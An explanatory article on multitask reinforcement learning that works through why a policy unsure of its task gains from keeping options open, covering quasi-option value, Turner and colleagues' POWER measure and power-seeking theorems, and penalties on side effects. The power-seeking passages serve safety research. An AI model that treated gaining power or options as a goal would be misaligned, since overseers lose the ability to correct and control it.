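# Task uncertainty and the value of keeping options open in multitask training

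## What are options, tasks and task information in multitask training?

Multitask training means training one decision rule on many tasks instead of building a separate rule for each. It is used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and collecting reward. A system following such a rule must sometimes act before its observations show which task it faces. It can then choose the best action for the most likely task, or an action that leaves it able to complete several of the tasks.

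Suppose a household robot has to leave the kitchen now so the floor can be mopped, and its owner will tell it what to fetch a minute later. Six days out of ten, the owner wants the drill, which is in the garage. On the other four, the owner wants the reading glasses, which are upstairs in the bedroom. The robot can reach the drill in two minutes through the back door, but the door locks behind it and there is no other way back into the house. It can also leave through the hall, which leads to both the drill and the glasses and takes four minutes to either.

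### Policy, reward and the training objective

A policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from what the robot has observed so far, and it is now usually a neural network. A reward function gives each situation a number. Here the robot gets 1 when it picks up the right object and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete run, which here starts with the order to leave the kitchen and ends when the robot picks something up or ten minutes have passed. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9 per minute, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9² = 0.81 after two minutes and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 after four.

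"Task" is a looser word. The Stanford lecture *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* treats a task as a complete decision problem, with its own states, actions, starting conditions, dynamics (how the world responds to each action) and reward. Two tasks may differ in any of these. An animated character that learns several manoeuvres faces different rewards in the same world. When several different robots learn to fold shirts, the bodies and the physics also differ.

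Here a task is only a reward function, and the dynamics stay the same across tasks unless the text states otherwise. For example, the drill task and the glasses task share the same house and the same lockable door. This definition separates uncertainty about the task from uncertainty about the dynamics. A robot that was unsure whether the back door locks might also prefer the hall, but it would be uncertain about the house rather than about what its owner wants.

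Write D for the distribution from which training draws its tasks, R_k for the reward function of task k, s_t for the state at time t, and T for the end of the episode. Multitask training then looks for the policy π with the highest

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{k\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_k(s_t)\right].$$

The sum is the discounted reward of one episode. The inner average is over possible episodes of task k under the policy, and the outer average is over tasks. Most importantly, π has no subscript k, so the same policy has to serve every task. Training therefore favours whatever gets the most reward on average, even where that isn't the best choice for any single task.

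The designers choose the weights in D. The figure of six days in ten in the formula represents the share of training episodes in which the drill was the right object, and the owner's real habits may differ.

### Task cues

A task cue is anything the policy observes that gives information about the current task. The Stanford lecture calls such a cue a "task identifier" and adds it to the state, which becomes a pair (s, z), where s is the ordinary state of the house and z identifies the task. A policy chooses its action from both s and z if it has a cue, and from s alone if it doesn't.

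Cues come in several forms, which differ in how much of the task they usually specify. A goal input directly describes the desired end state, for example as coordinates on the garage workbench or a picture of the drill in the robot's gripper. Training can then compute the reward from the goal, as the negative of the distance between the current state and the goal, or as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

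An instruction describes the task in words. The Stanford lecture gives the examples "flatten the towel" and "hang the towel", which require different actions soon after the robot picks up the towel. In recent robot policies, the instruction is a prompt for a language model that the designers have trained further on robot data. Words can leave a task ambiguous, which coordinates rarely do. For example, "bring me the charger" is an underspecified instruction in a house with two chargers because it fits two tasks that require different actions.

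Context is whatever else the policy has observed that bears on the task. A half-built shelf on the kitchen table makes the drill likelier, and an open newspaper makes the glasses likelier. Reward that arrives early in an episode counts as context too, since it rules out tasks that would not have paid it. Context of this sort often moves the odds without settling anything. (The lecture also lists a plain task number and a video demonstration. A number works like a goal input, provided the policy has learned what each number stands for, and a video may be as exact as coordinates or as vague as a hint.)

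Here, a policy "knows" its task when its observations so far fit only one task and its actions depend on that fact. A network that receives a clear cue but fails to use it does not know its task in this sense. The timing of a cue matters as much as its clarity. The owner's call is unambiguous, but it comes a minute after the robot has had to pick a door. If the call came before the choice, the comparison between the doors would be quite different.

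### Commitment, options and option value

A commitment is an action that makes some outcomes impossible or harder to reach. Leaving by the back door is a full commitment because the agent can't get the glasses for the rest of the episode. Taking the hall is a slight commitment because the agent can still reach the drill, but only by a slower route.

A policy's options, as the word is used here, are the outcomes it can still reach. Reinforcement learning also uses "option" as a technical term for a skill that runs over many steps, such as "go through the door", with its own rule for when to stop, but that sense is not used here. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal version of the first sense. A starting state and a policy determine how much discounted time the policy will spend in each state. Different policies may produce different patterns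 of visits, and the options at a state are the patterns that some policy can produce from there. A state that the agent can never leave offers only one pattern. The robot in the hall has more options than the robot in the garage with the door shut behind it.

The reward the robot can expect depends on when it learns its task. An informed policy learns the task at the start of the episode, an adaptive policy can learn it during the episode, and a blind policy never learns it.

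| Policy | Learns the task | Best way out of the kitchen | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | before it moves | back door for the drill, hall for the glasses | 0.75 |
| Adaptive | a minute after it moves | hall | 0.66 |
| Blind | never | back door | 0.49 |

The informed robot earns 0.81 on drill days, which are six days in ten, and 0.66 on glasses days, for an average of 0.75. The adaptive robot goes through the hall, hears the call in time to go to the right place every day, and earns 0.66. If it left by the back door, it would earn 0.81 on drill days and nothing on glasses days, for an average of 0.49. The blind robot can also earn at most 0.49, because the route through the hall is longer and it would still have to guess the task.

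Option value is the extra expected reward from keeping several outcomes reachable until the policy has learned more about its task. For the adaptive robot it is 0.66 − 0.49 = 0.17. This figure already accounts for the longer route, so it can be negative. If the drill were the right object on nine days in ten, the back door would earn 0.73 and the hall still 0.66. Hedging means acting so that several possible tasks stay achievable, while doing somewhat worse on the most likely one. The adaptive robot hedges when it takes the hall, which loses it two minutes on drill days. Hedging in this sense is different from cautious wording, which is what people usually mean by the term when they talk about language models.

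### Whose ignorance, and of what?

Writers on artificial intelligence often use formulas with a probability distribution over goals, but the distribution can represent quite different things. In the robot's table above, it represents uncertainty about the current task when the policy acts. The policy has to choose a door before the call, so it has to use the same first move on drill days and glasses days.

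On a second reading, the agent knows its task but an observer does not. Suppose the owner whispered the request to the robot before it left, and a neighbour across the street did not hear it. On the odds given, the neighbour can predict that the robot will leave by the back door with probability 0.6 and by the hall with probability 0.4. But the robot never hedges, because it knows the request, and on drill days it goes straight for the drill. A robot that didn't know the request could have the same probabilities as the neighbour, but it would behave differently from this one.

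In symbols the difference is the order of two operations. Let V_k(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π on task k. A policy that does not know its task can earn at most

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[V_k(\pi)\right],$$

where π ranges over rules that use only what the robot has observed by the time it acts. The neighbour who wonders how well the robot will do calculates

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\max_{\pi}V_k(\pi)\right],$$

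with a fresh best policy for every task. The second number is never smaller than the first. In the kitchen they are 0.66 and 0.75.

In the best-known formal work on keeping options open, Turner and colleagues study which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They introduce their distribution over reward functions from an observer's point of view, with the remark that "we may be unsure which reward function an agent will optimize". The distribution does not describe the agent's own uncertainty, because the agent in their theorems has a definite reward function and acts optimally for it. Even POWER, their measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve, takes the best policy for each reward function before averaging. They add that the distribution need not describe anyone's uncertainty, since the theorems also cover a distribution that puts all its weight on a single reward function.

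Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more explicit. To make precise the claim of instrumental convergence, that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, he imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random. The draw represents ignorance about the agent's final goals, so he asks that it favour no outcome over another in advance and rule out no assignment of values to outcomes. The agent itself has one fixed utility function, and at every fork in a decision tree it takes the branch with the highest expected utility. It may be uncertain about chance events further along the tree, but it is certain of its own goals.

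So a theorem of this sort can show that many goals favour the hall without showing that a robot uncertain about its task would choose it. The converse also fails. In the kitchen, the hall is the best first move for an adaptive robot, even though it is the wrong move for the robot's actual task on six days in ten.

The robot can also be uncertain about later tasks. Suppose it has heard "drill" but doesn't know what the owner will want tomorrow. Leaving the garage door unlocked or stopping to charge its battery might help with tomorrow's request. But if the episode ends when the robot picks up the drill, the training objective gives it no reason to do either, because the objective doesn't include tomorrow's reward. If a designer scored the robot over a whole week, the week's requests would form one long task, of which the robot had heard only the beginning, so it would be uncertain about its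 current task. Apart from such longer episodes, uncertainty about future tasks is outside the subject here. The subject is the case in the first version of the story, where the robot must choose a door before it hears a request.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists studied this choice long before it arose in robot training. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) starts from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that empirical studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probabilities as if it were certain. The paper considers a wilderness area that could be irreversibly developed while the benefits of preserving it are still uncertain. A planner who expects to learn more about those benefits should value preservation more than one who ignores the chance of learning, and the difference is called the quasi-option value. The "quasi"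 distinguishes it from an older notion of option value based on risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher's planner is risk-neutral, so only averages matter, as in the training objective above.

The robot also has a quasi-option value, which differs from its option value. Going into the hall is worth 0.66 to a robot that will hear the call and 0.39 to one that will not and must guess the drill. The quasi-option value is the difference, about 0.26. It can never be negative, because a robot can always ignore what it hears. A robot that was going to guess anyway loses about 0.09 by taking the longer route (0.49 − 0.39, before rounding), and subtracting this loss from the quasi-option value gives the option value of 0.17.

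Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion in the same year as Arrow and Fisher, and economists call it the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, write that a rational agent who expects more information before its later choices will take a less irreversible position today. They tested this on people and report strong support. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares quasi-option value with Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a firm facing an irreversible outlay can wait a period and learn what the returns will be.

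The effect holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as a door, and for benefits that rise in a straight line. It does not hold in general when the decision-maker chooses how much to invest and the benefits are nonlinear. It also depends on learning. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, as is the case for the blind robot.

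Wilderness planners are uncertain about facts, namely what the land will turn out to be worth. The robot is uncertain about which outcome counts as success, and for that the nearer ancestor is Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps considered a person who first chooses a set of alternatives, as one might choose a restaurant for its menu, and only later picks one item from it. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if a set is always at least as good as any part of it. The telling case is the one in which two sets together are strictly better than either alone. Somebody with a single, settled taste would never rank them so, because the combined menu would be worth exactly as much as the better of the two. Uncertainty about one's future taste explains the ranking. If u_k(x) is the value of item x under taste k, a menu M is worth

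$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\max_{x\in M}u_k(x)\right].$$

Leave out walking time and give the right object a value of 1. A menu with only the drill is then worth 0.6 to the robot's owner, one with only the glasses 0.4, and one with both is worth 1. For "taste" read "task", and this is the robot in the hall, which picks from the menu after the call has come. (The formula takes the best item for each taste separately, as the neighbour's sum did, but here the choice of menu comes before anyone knows the taste.)

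Kreps proved that choices with this pattern can be represented as if the person were uncertain about future tastes. But a trained network can choose this way without being uncertain about its task. A robot that always takes the hall, for example, may do so only because its designers gave it a small reward for staying indoors.

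## Why is flexibility worth something to a policy that does not know its task?

In the kitchen example, unequal odds, different route lengths and a discount rate all affect which door is best, so a smaller example makes it easier to see where the value of flexibility comes from. A delivery robot stands in a corridor with a parcel for one of two offices, north or south. These are its two possible tasks, and they are equally likely. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the correct office and 0 for entering the other. Each office door locks behind it, so it can only try one. It can go in now, or it can wait in the corridor for a penalty of 0.1. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that a message will arrive with the name of the correct office. If no message comes, the robot has to guess.

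Going in now earns 0.5 on average. A robot that waits earns 1 when the message comes and 0.5 on average when it doesn't, less the cost of waiting:

$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5-0.1=0.8.$$

Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 more than going in at once. This result rests on four premises:

- The tasks reward different outcomes.
- Some actions are commitments.
- The policy is unsure which task it faces.
- The policy will learn more about its task before it has to choose.

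### How large is the gain?

Now suppose the parcel has a smudged label that looks like "north". Let q be the chance that the robot's best reading of this cue is right, p the chance that it learns its task in time if it waits, and c the cost of waiting. With no label at all, q is 0.5. A robot that goes in at once earns q on average. A robot that waits earns 1 with probability p and q otherwise, minus c. The gain from waiting is the difference:

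$$\left[p+(1-p)q-c\right]-q=p(1-q)-c.$$

The term p(1−q) is the probability that the robot would have guessed wrong and a message arrives to correct it. The robot loses c every time, whether or not the message changes anything.

With p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the gain from waiting is 0.3 at q = 0.5 and 0.14 at q = 0.7. At q = 1 it is −0.1, because the robot gives up c to hear something it already knows. The gain reaches zero at q = 1 − c/p, which here is 0.875, so above that value waiting is not worthwhile even if the label is not perfectly legible.

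A wrong delivery may also do actual damage. If it costs L, the robot that goes in at once earns q − (1−q)L, and the gain from waiting becomes

$$p(1-q)(1+L)-c.$$

With L = 9 the break-even point rises to 0.9875, so even a robot that is 98% sure of the label should wait. This formula assumes that the robot must deliver the parcel somewhere. If it can keep the parcel and earn 0, it should never guess when q is below 0.9, because a guess would lose more than it gains on average. Its alternative to waiting is then to do nothing, so the gain from waiting can't exceed p − c, or 0.7, but the break-even point stays at 0.9875.

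In the corridor, the quasi-option value is p(1−q). At q = 0.9 it is 0.08, but waiting loses 0.1, so the robot should go in even though the message might have helped it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, makes the same distinction between the value of learning and the net value of waiting in a two-period model of an irreversible choice.

Waiting for the message raises the robot's chance of picking the correct office from q to q + p(1−q). A message that is only partly informative can also raise it, but only if it can change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot puts the chance of "north" at 70%, and a weak hint will move that figure to either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. The robot goes north in both cases and is right 70% of the time on average, as before, so it has wasted the 0.1 it gave up by waiting, even though it has learned something about its task.

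### What happens without each premise?

Each of the first four rows in this table drops only one premise from the original example, in which the parcel has no label.

| Premise dropped | Change to the example | Go in now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks reward different outcomes | Either office will do | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Some actions are commitments | The doors don't lock and switching is free | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
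| The policy is unsure of its task | The robot knows the office before it moves | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| The policy will learn more in time | No message ever comes | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| None | Original example | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If any one of the premises fails completely, the robot that waits loses exactly the penalty for waiting. In practice, a premise is more likely to hold partly, and the formula gives how much of the benefit remains.

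The gain from waiting depends on how much the tasks differ. If delivering to the wrong office still earns a reward of w, because someone there will eventually carry the parcel across, the gain shrinks to p(1−q)(1−w) − c. With no label, waiting stops being worthwhile once w reaches 0.75. A training set of thousands of tasks could therefore give a policy very little reason to hedge if most of those tasks call for nearly the same actions.

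Commitments also vary in how binding they are. Suppose a robot in the wrong office can get out again at a cost of k, where k is at most 1. If it goes in now and the message then tells it to switch, it loses k rather than the whole reward. The gain from waiting is p(1−q)k − c, so with no label the robot should wait only if k is more than 0.25. (This assumes that the message reaches the robot inside the office as easily as in the corridor.)

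Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof for the case where a commitment is total, meaning that the decision-maker can't act on anything learned afterward. Better information then doesn't change the value of committing, and it can't lower the value of waiting. So if waiting is best when the decision-maker expects a little information, it is also best when they expect more.

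The effect of expected learning is less predictable when commitments are partial. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not back again. The more the planner expects to learn, the less farmland they pave in the first period. In another example, a person decides how much of their wealth to consume now, which also limits what they can do later. The prospect of earlier information can raise or lower consumption today, depending on the person's preferences. Better information helps people use their savings well, which may encourage them to save more or may mean they need to save less. So a policy that expects to learn more will not necessarily keep more in reserve.

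Uncertainty can matter even if one outcome looks much better than the other. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, consider a partly hypothetical case of a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Mexico. They assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat will bring any future benefit, and a 90% chance that developing the land will. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Even so, the chance to learn before choosing is worth $0.328 billion, because the planner can still develop the land later if the plant turns out to be useless. The planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

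Fisher and Hanemann also compare a planner who will learn the true benefits by the second period with one who will learn nothing. If both leave the land undeveloped at first, the one who learns does at least as well on average. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, similarly relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. In the corridor with no label, waiting is worthwhile only if the robot has at least a 20% chance of receiving a message before the offices close.

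What the planner learns must also not depend on developing the land, a condition that Fisher and Hanemann describe as very important. This seems reasonable in their example, where researchers, not developers, study the plant. It is a less safe assumption for a robot. If the robot can find out where the parcel belongs only by going into an office and asking, then it learns nothing by waiting in the corridor, and p is zero.

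### Why does a blind policy have no use for flexibility?

The table shows the most that each of the three policies from the kitchen can earn on average in the corridor. The informed robot knows the office at the start, the adaptive robot may get a message, and the blind robot will never get one.

| Policy | No label (q = 0.5) | Poor label (q = 0.7) | Good label (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
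| Adaptive | 0.8, by waiting | 0.84, by waiting | 0.9, by going in |
| Blind | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With no label, the adaptive robot earns 0.2 less than the informed one. Half of this gap comes from waiting and half from wrong guesses when no message arrives. The adaptive robot earns 0.3 more than the blind one, and this difference is its option value. With a good label, the adaptive robot behaves like the blind one because the message isn't worth waiting for.

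The blind robot is as ignorant at the start as the adaptive one, but it should go in immediately. This is true of blind policies much more generally, for a reason that takes only a few lines of mathematics. Let w_π(s) be the average discounted time that policy π spends in state s. The value of the policy on task k is then

$$V_k(\pi)=\sum_s w_\pi(s)\,R_k(s).$$

A blind policy gets no information about its task, so it can't behave differently on different tasks, and w_π(s) is the same for all of them. The average over tasks therefore applies only to the rewards:

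$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[V_k(\pi)\right]=\sum_s w_\pi(s)\,\bar R(s),\qquad \bar R(s)=\mathbb{E}_k\left[R_k(s)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the value of π on a single task whose reward function is the mean reward R̄. So the best blind policy for the whole set of tasks is the optimal policy for that single task.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for worlds with finitely many states. They studied a different problem, in which a learner watches an expert and tries to infer what reward the expert is pursuing. The expert's behaviour usually fits several reward functions, so the learner has a probability distribution over them and must still choose a policy. By the theorem, it can average the rewards over that distribution and solve an ordinary problem with a single reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result to continuous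 states and actions, provided that the state and action sets are compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary coordinates) and total reward is bounded.

In the corridor with no label, the mean reward is 0.5 in each office. A robot that maximises mean reward gains nothing by waiting, since no message will raise either office's mean above 0.5. Similarly, if a designer trains a network on a thousand tasks with no cue and no way to find out the task during an episode, the network can do no better than one trained on the average of those tasks, so variety among the tasks doesn't by itself make the network keep its options open.

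The adaptive robot escapes this result because its behaviour depends on the task once the message arrives. It ends up in the north office 90% of the time when the parcel belongs there, and only 10% of the time when it doesn't. No single set of visiting times describes both cases, so averaging the rewards first would throw away the benefit of the message. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, recover the blind case as a limit, in which the moment when the agent learns its reward function recedes into the indefinite future. (The robot here has only one chance of a message, and repeated chances change the calculation.)

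A blind policy can still appear to hedge. Suppose the robot can also leave the parcel at reception, which earns a reward of 0.6 on either task. Reception then has the highest mean reward, so the blind robot goes there and avoids both offices. It chooses this compromise because reception is a decent outcome on both tasks, whereas the corridor is only useful for getting somewhere else. The adaptive robot would still wait in the corridor and use reception as its fallback, for an average reward of 0.82.

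Flexibility can also help a blind policy when the world is uncertain. If either office door might be jammed, the blind robot has a reason to stand where it can reach both. But a robot with a single, fixed task might do the same, so this benefit does not depend on task uncertainty. Task uncertainty makes flexibility valuable only if the policy can expect some of that uncertainty to be resolved in time to act on it.

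### Noisy evidence and gradual commitment

Evidence about a task often arrives gradually, and a robot may have to start moving before it has all of it. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study a model with both features. The decision-maker moves along a line with a reward at each end. It knows the value of one reward and has to estimate the other from noisy readings that arrive at set times. Delay and the effort of moving both reduce its payoff. Movement is deterministic, so the decision-maker is uncertain only about the reward function, as in the corridor.

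Wang and colleagues compute the best possible behaviour rather than training a network. In one example, the known reward is worth 1, and the uncertain reward is estimated at 1.10 after the first reading. If the second reading raises the estimate to 1.90, the decision-maker goes straight for the uncertain reward and takes it before a third reading can arrive. If the estimate falls to 0.85, the decision-maker starts to move towards the known reward but puts off the final decision. If the estimate stays at 1.10, the decision-maker remains uncommitted, although it could reach the uncertain reward before the next reading.

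They then compare a decision-maker that will get a second reading with one that must act on the first alone, much like the adaptive and blind robots. Delay is often optimal for the one that expects another reading, most commonly when the two rewards are close together relative to the noise and waiting carries little penalty. This pattern appears both when the decision-maker controls its speed directly and in a nonlinear model of its movement.

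It might seem odd that a near tie should justify waiting, since either choice would then pay about the same. But if the readings are noisy, two rewards can have similar estimates and quite different true values. Another reading is also most likely to change the choice when the estimates are level. In the version with equally noisy readings, the most that one further reading can add to the expected reward, after j readings, is

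$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, this is 0.141 after the first reading, 0.081 after the second and 0.024 after the eighth. The benefit keeps falling while the cost of waiting for each reading stays the same.

Wang and colleagues use this to prove that, under certain conditions, further readings can't improve the result after some point. The readings must be equally noisy and evenly spaced, and how the decision-maker moves can't depend on its beliefs. The cost of reaching the chosen reward must also have an upper limit that holds from any position, and waiting for one more reading must cost more than that limit. In their worked example, the wait costs 0.05 and reaching a reward costs at most 0.0253. The decision-maker can then ignore every reading after the eighth, and it may well stop earlier. The theorem gives no cut-off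 when waiting costs less than the limit, even though delay is most attractive in their simulations when the cost of waiting is low.

In the corridor, the robot can't affect p. In another version of the model, readings become more accurate as the decision-maker approaches the uncertain reward, so it can get better information by moving closer. Sometimes it should do so even though the known reward currently looks better. Asking a question similarly means giving something up to get information.

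In one pair of runs, both decision-makers start from the same position and get the same readings, the first of which slightly favours the known reward. One decision-maker's readings improve as it gets closer to the uncertain reward, so it moves that way, gets a second reading that slightly favours the uncertain reward, and takes it. The other's readings don't improve, so it has no reason to go closer and drifts towards the known reward. Its second reading also favours the uncertain reward, at 1.01 against 1, but by then the difference is too small to justify turning back.

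## How much is flexibility worth when the task is revealed later?

The delivery robot in the corridor had one chance to receive a message and took a fixed penalty for waiting. But often a message could come at any step, and nobody knows which. Turner and colleagues model this situation as a delayed specification game in their work on side effects. They compare it to a driver without a passenger waiting near many likely customers, and to an empty restaurant preparing for a range of orders.

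An assistant and a human play the game. A reward function is drawn at random from a distribution D, and the human sees which one. The assistant sees the whole state of the world and knows D, but it doesn't know which function was drawn. The true reward counts from the first step, although the assistant can't observe it. At a random time t, the human states the entire reward function in a single turn, and the assistant then follows the best policy for it. The remaining problem is to find the assistant's policy before t, which Turner and colleagues call the prefix policy.

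### What POWER measures

How well the assistant can do after the message depends on where it is when the message comes. Suppose a robot with a discount rate γ of 0.9 stands at a fork and has two equally likely possible tasks. One branch leads to a dead end, where the robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step on either task. The other leads to a junction, where it gets no reward but can enter one of two rooms. One room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, and the task determines which room gives the reward. The robot can stay at the junction as long as it likes, but it can't return to the fork, and it can't leave a room or the dead end after entering.

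The dead end is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. At the junction, a robot that has just learned its task gets nothing on that step and 1 on every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that picks a room without knowing its task is right half the time, so a room is worth 5 on average.

POWER puts such figures on a common scale. If V*_k(s) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn on task k from state s, then

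$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{k\sim D}\left[V^*_k(s)-R_k(s)\right].$$

The formula leaves out the reward for the current step because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step and keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. The junction has a POWER of 1, the dead end 0.6 and each room 0.5. Each value is the average reward per future step for a robot that learns its task in that place.

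In the paper that introduced POWER, Turner and colleagues calculate it for the case where each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws. With n such states within one step, counting the current one, POWER is n/(n+1), so the second option adds 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01. A state adds less if the agent can't stay there. If the agent can visit the other state but must return immediately, POWER at γ = 0.9 is only 0.59.

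However, a state can have high POWER without offering many options. If the dead end gave a reward of 1 per step on both tasks, it would have as much POWER as the junction, even though it offers only one outcome. POWER also depends on D. If D puts all its weight on rewarding one state that the agent can't leave, that state has the maximum POWER.

Like the neighbour's sum in the kitchen example, POWER takes the best value for each reward function first and then averages. This order matches the agent's situation in the delayed game, where it will know its reward function by the time it has to choose the best policy for that function.

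### Before and after the message

Turner and colleagues prove that the expected return of a prefix policy π splits into two parts. With R̄ for the mean reward function and s_i for the state at step i, the return per step is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_D(s_t,\gamma)\right],$$

where both averages are over the time of the message and the states that π visits.

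The proof cuts the episode at t. Before the message, the assistant is in the position of a blind policy, so only mean reward matters. After the message, the assistant earns the most that anyone could earn on the true task from s_t, and the average of that over tasks is what POWER measures. (The sum includes step t itself because POWER leaves that step out.)

As the message comes later and later, γ^{t+1} goes to zero and the second part disappears. This is the blind case again, so the robot at the fork should take the dead end. If the message is certain to come at step 0, the prefix policy never runs, so all prefix policies are equally good.

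Between these limits, the assistant has to trade mean reward against POWER. If every state is equal on one of these, only the other matters. For example, when the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same mean reward, so only POWER matters. An assistant that doesn't discount future rewards should also consider only POWER, since any finite wait is negligible over an endless future.

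The timing of the message matters as well as its likelihood. If the robot knows that the message will come exactly n steps after it reaches the junction, going there is worth 9 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 6.56 for n = 3 and 5.90 for n = 4, so the robot should go only if the wait is at most three steps. If the message comes at a random time, a longer average wait can be worthwhile, because discounting makes the value gained from an early message larger than the value lost from an equally late one.

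### A chance of a message at every step

The game becomes much simpler if the message has the same probability p of arriving at every step, however long the assistant has already waited. Let W(s) be the assistant's expected return when it arrives in state s and doesn't yet know whether this step will bring the message. With probability p it does, and the assistant earns V*_k(s) on the true task. Otherwise, it collects the mean reward, chooses an action a and faces the same question in the next state s′:

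$$W(s)=p\,\mathbb{E}_k\left[V^*_k(s)\right]+(1-p)\left(\bar R(s)+\gamma\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[W(s')\right]\right).$$

This is the standard equation for an ordinary decision problem with a single known reward function,

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_k\left[R_k(s)\right]+p\,\mathbb{E}_k\left[V^*_k(s)\right],$$

and a discount rate of (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues prove that any optimal policy for this substitute problem is an optimal prefix policy. The extra discounting reflects the chance that the assistant's ignorance ends before the next step, while the second term of R′ credits it in advance for everything it could earn afterward.

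This saves a lot of computation. In general, when an agent can't observe something relevant, its best action may depend on everything it has seen so far. Finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method. But in the delayed game, the assistant knows only D until the message comes, and it knows its task afterward. Because p is constant, the assistant also doesn't need to count steps, so its best action before the message depends only on the current state. With K possible tasks, a designer can solve K ordinary problems to get the values V*_k, average them, and then solve one more ordinary problem.

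A designer who knows only that the message arrives after t_avg steps on average can set p to 1/t_avg. The resulting distribution of arrival times is the least informative one with that average.

At the fork, with p = 0.2, the junction pays a reward R′ of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 per step in the substitute problem, although it pays nothing on either real task. The dead end pays 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.68. The discount rate is 0.72, so the junction is worth 1.8/0.28 = 6.43 and the dead end 6, as before. For any p, waiting at the junction is worth

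$$\frac{9p}{1-0.9(1-p)}=\frac{9p}{0.1+0.9p},$$

which is more than 6 once p exceeds 1/6. The table also shows a robot that goes to the junction and guesses a room if no message comes on arrival.

| Chance of a message per step | Junction, waiting | Junction, guessing at once | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 4.95 | 6 |
| 1/6 | 6 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 6.43 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.18 | 6.75 | 6 |
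| 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

At the break-even point, the robot waits an average of five steps after it arrives. If the message always took exactly five steps, the junction would be worth only 5.31, so the rest of its value at break-even comes from the spread of arrival times. The break-even point depends heavily on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the dead end is worth 60, and the junction is better when p exceeds 1/66. With γ below 0.6, the robot should take the dead end even if the message is certain to be waiting at the junction, because the extra step to the room reduces the reward too much.

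### Side effects and two gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues designed the game with badly specified rewards in mind. Here the task is uncertain because designers write down a reward function, see what goes wrong and correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive factory equipment.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had already proposed a remedy called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The agent optimises the reward it has, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could do on a set of other, auxiliary reward functions. In the version that Turner and colleagues later tested against the delayed game, an agent in state s that chooses action a receives

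$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R_{\text{env}}(s,a)-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q^*_i(s,a)-Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

R_env is the reward the designers wrote, ∅ means doing nothing for a step, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Q*_i(s,a) is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s, and N is the number of such functions.

The auxiliary functions can be random. In the 2019 experiments, as few as five stopped an agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too, so an agent can protect its ability to pursue the correct goal without knowing what it is. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then used a single random reward function in SafeLife, a set of much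 larger test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

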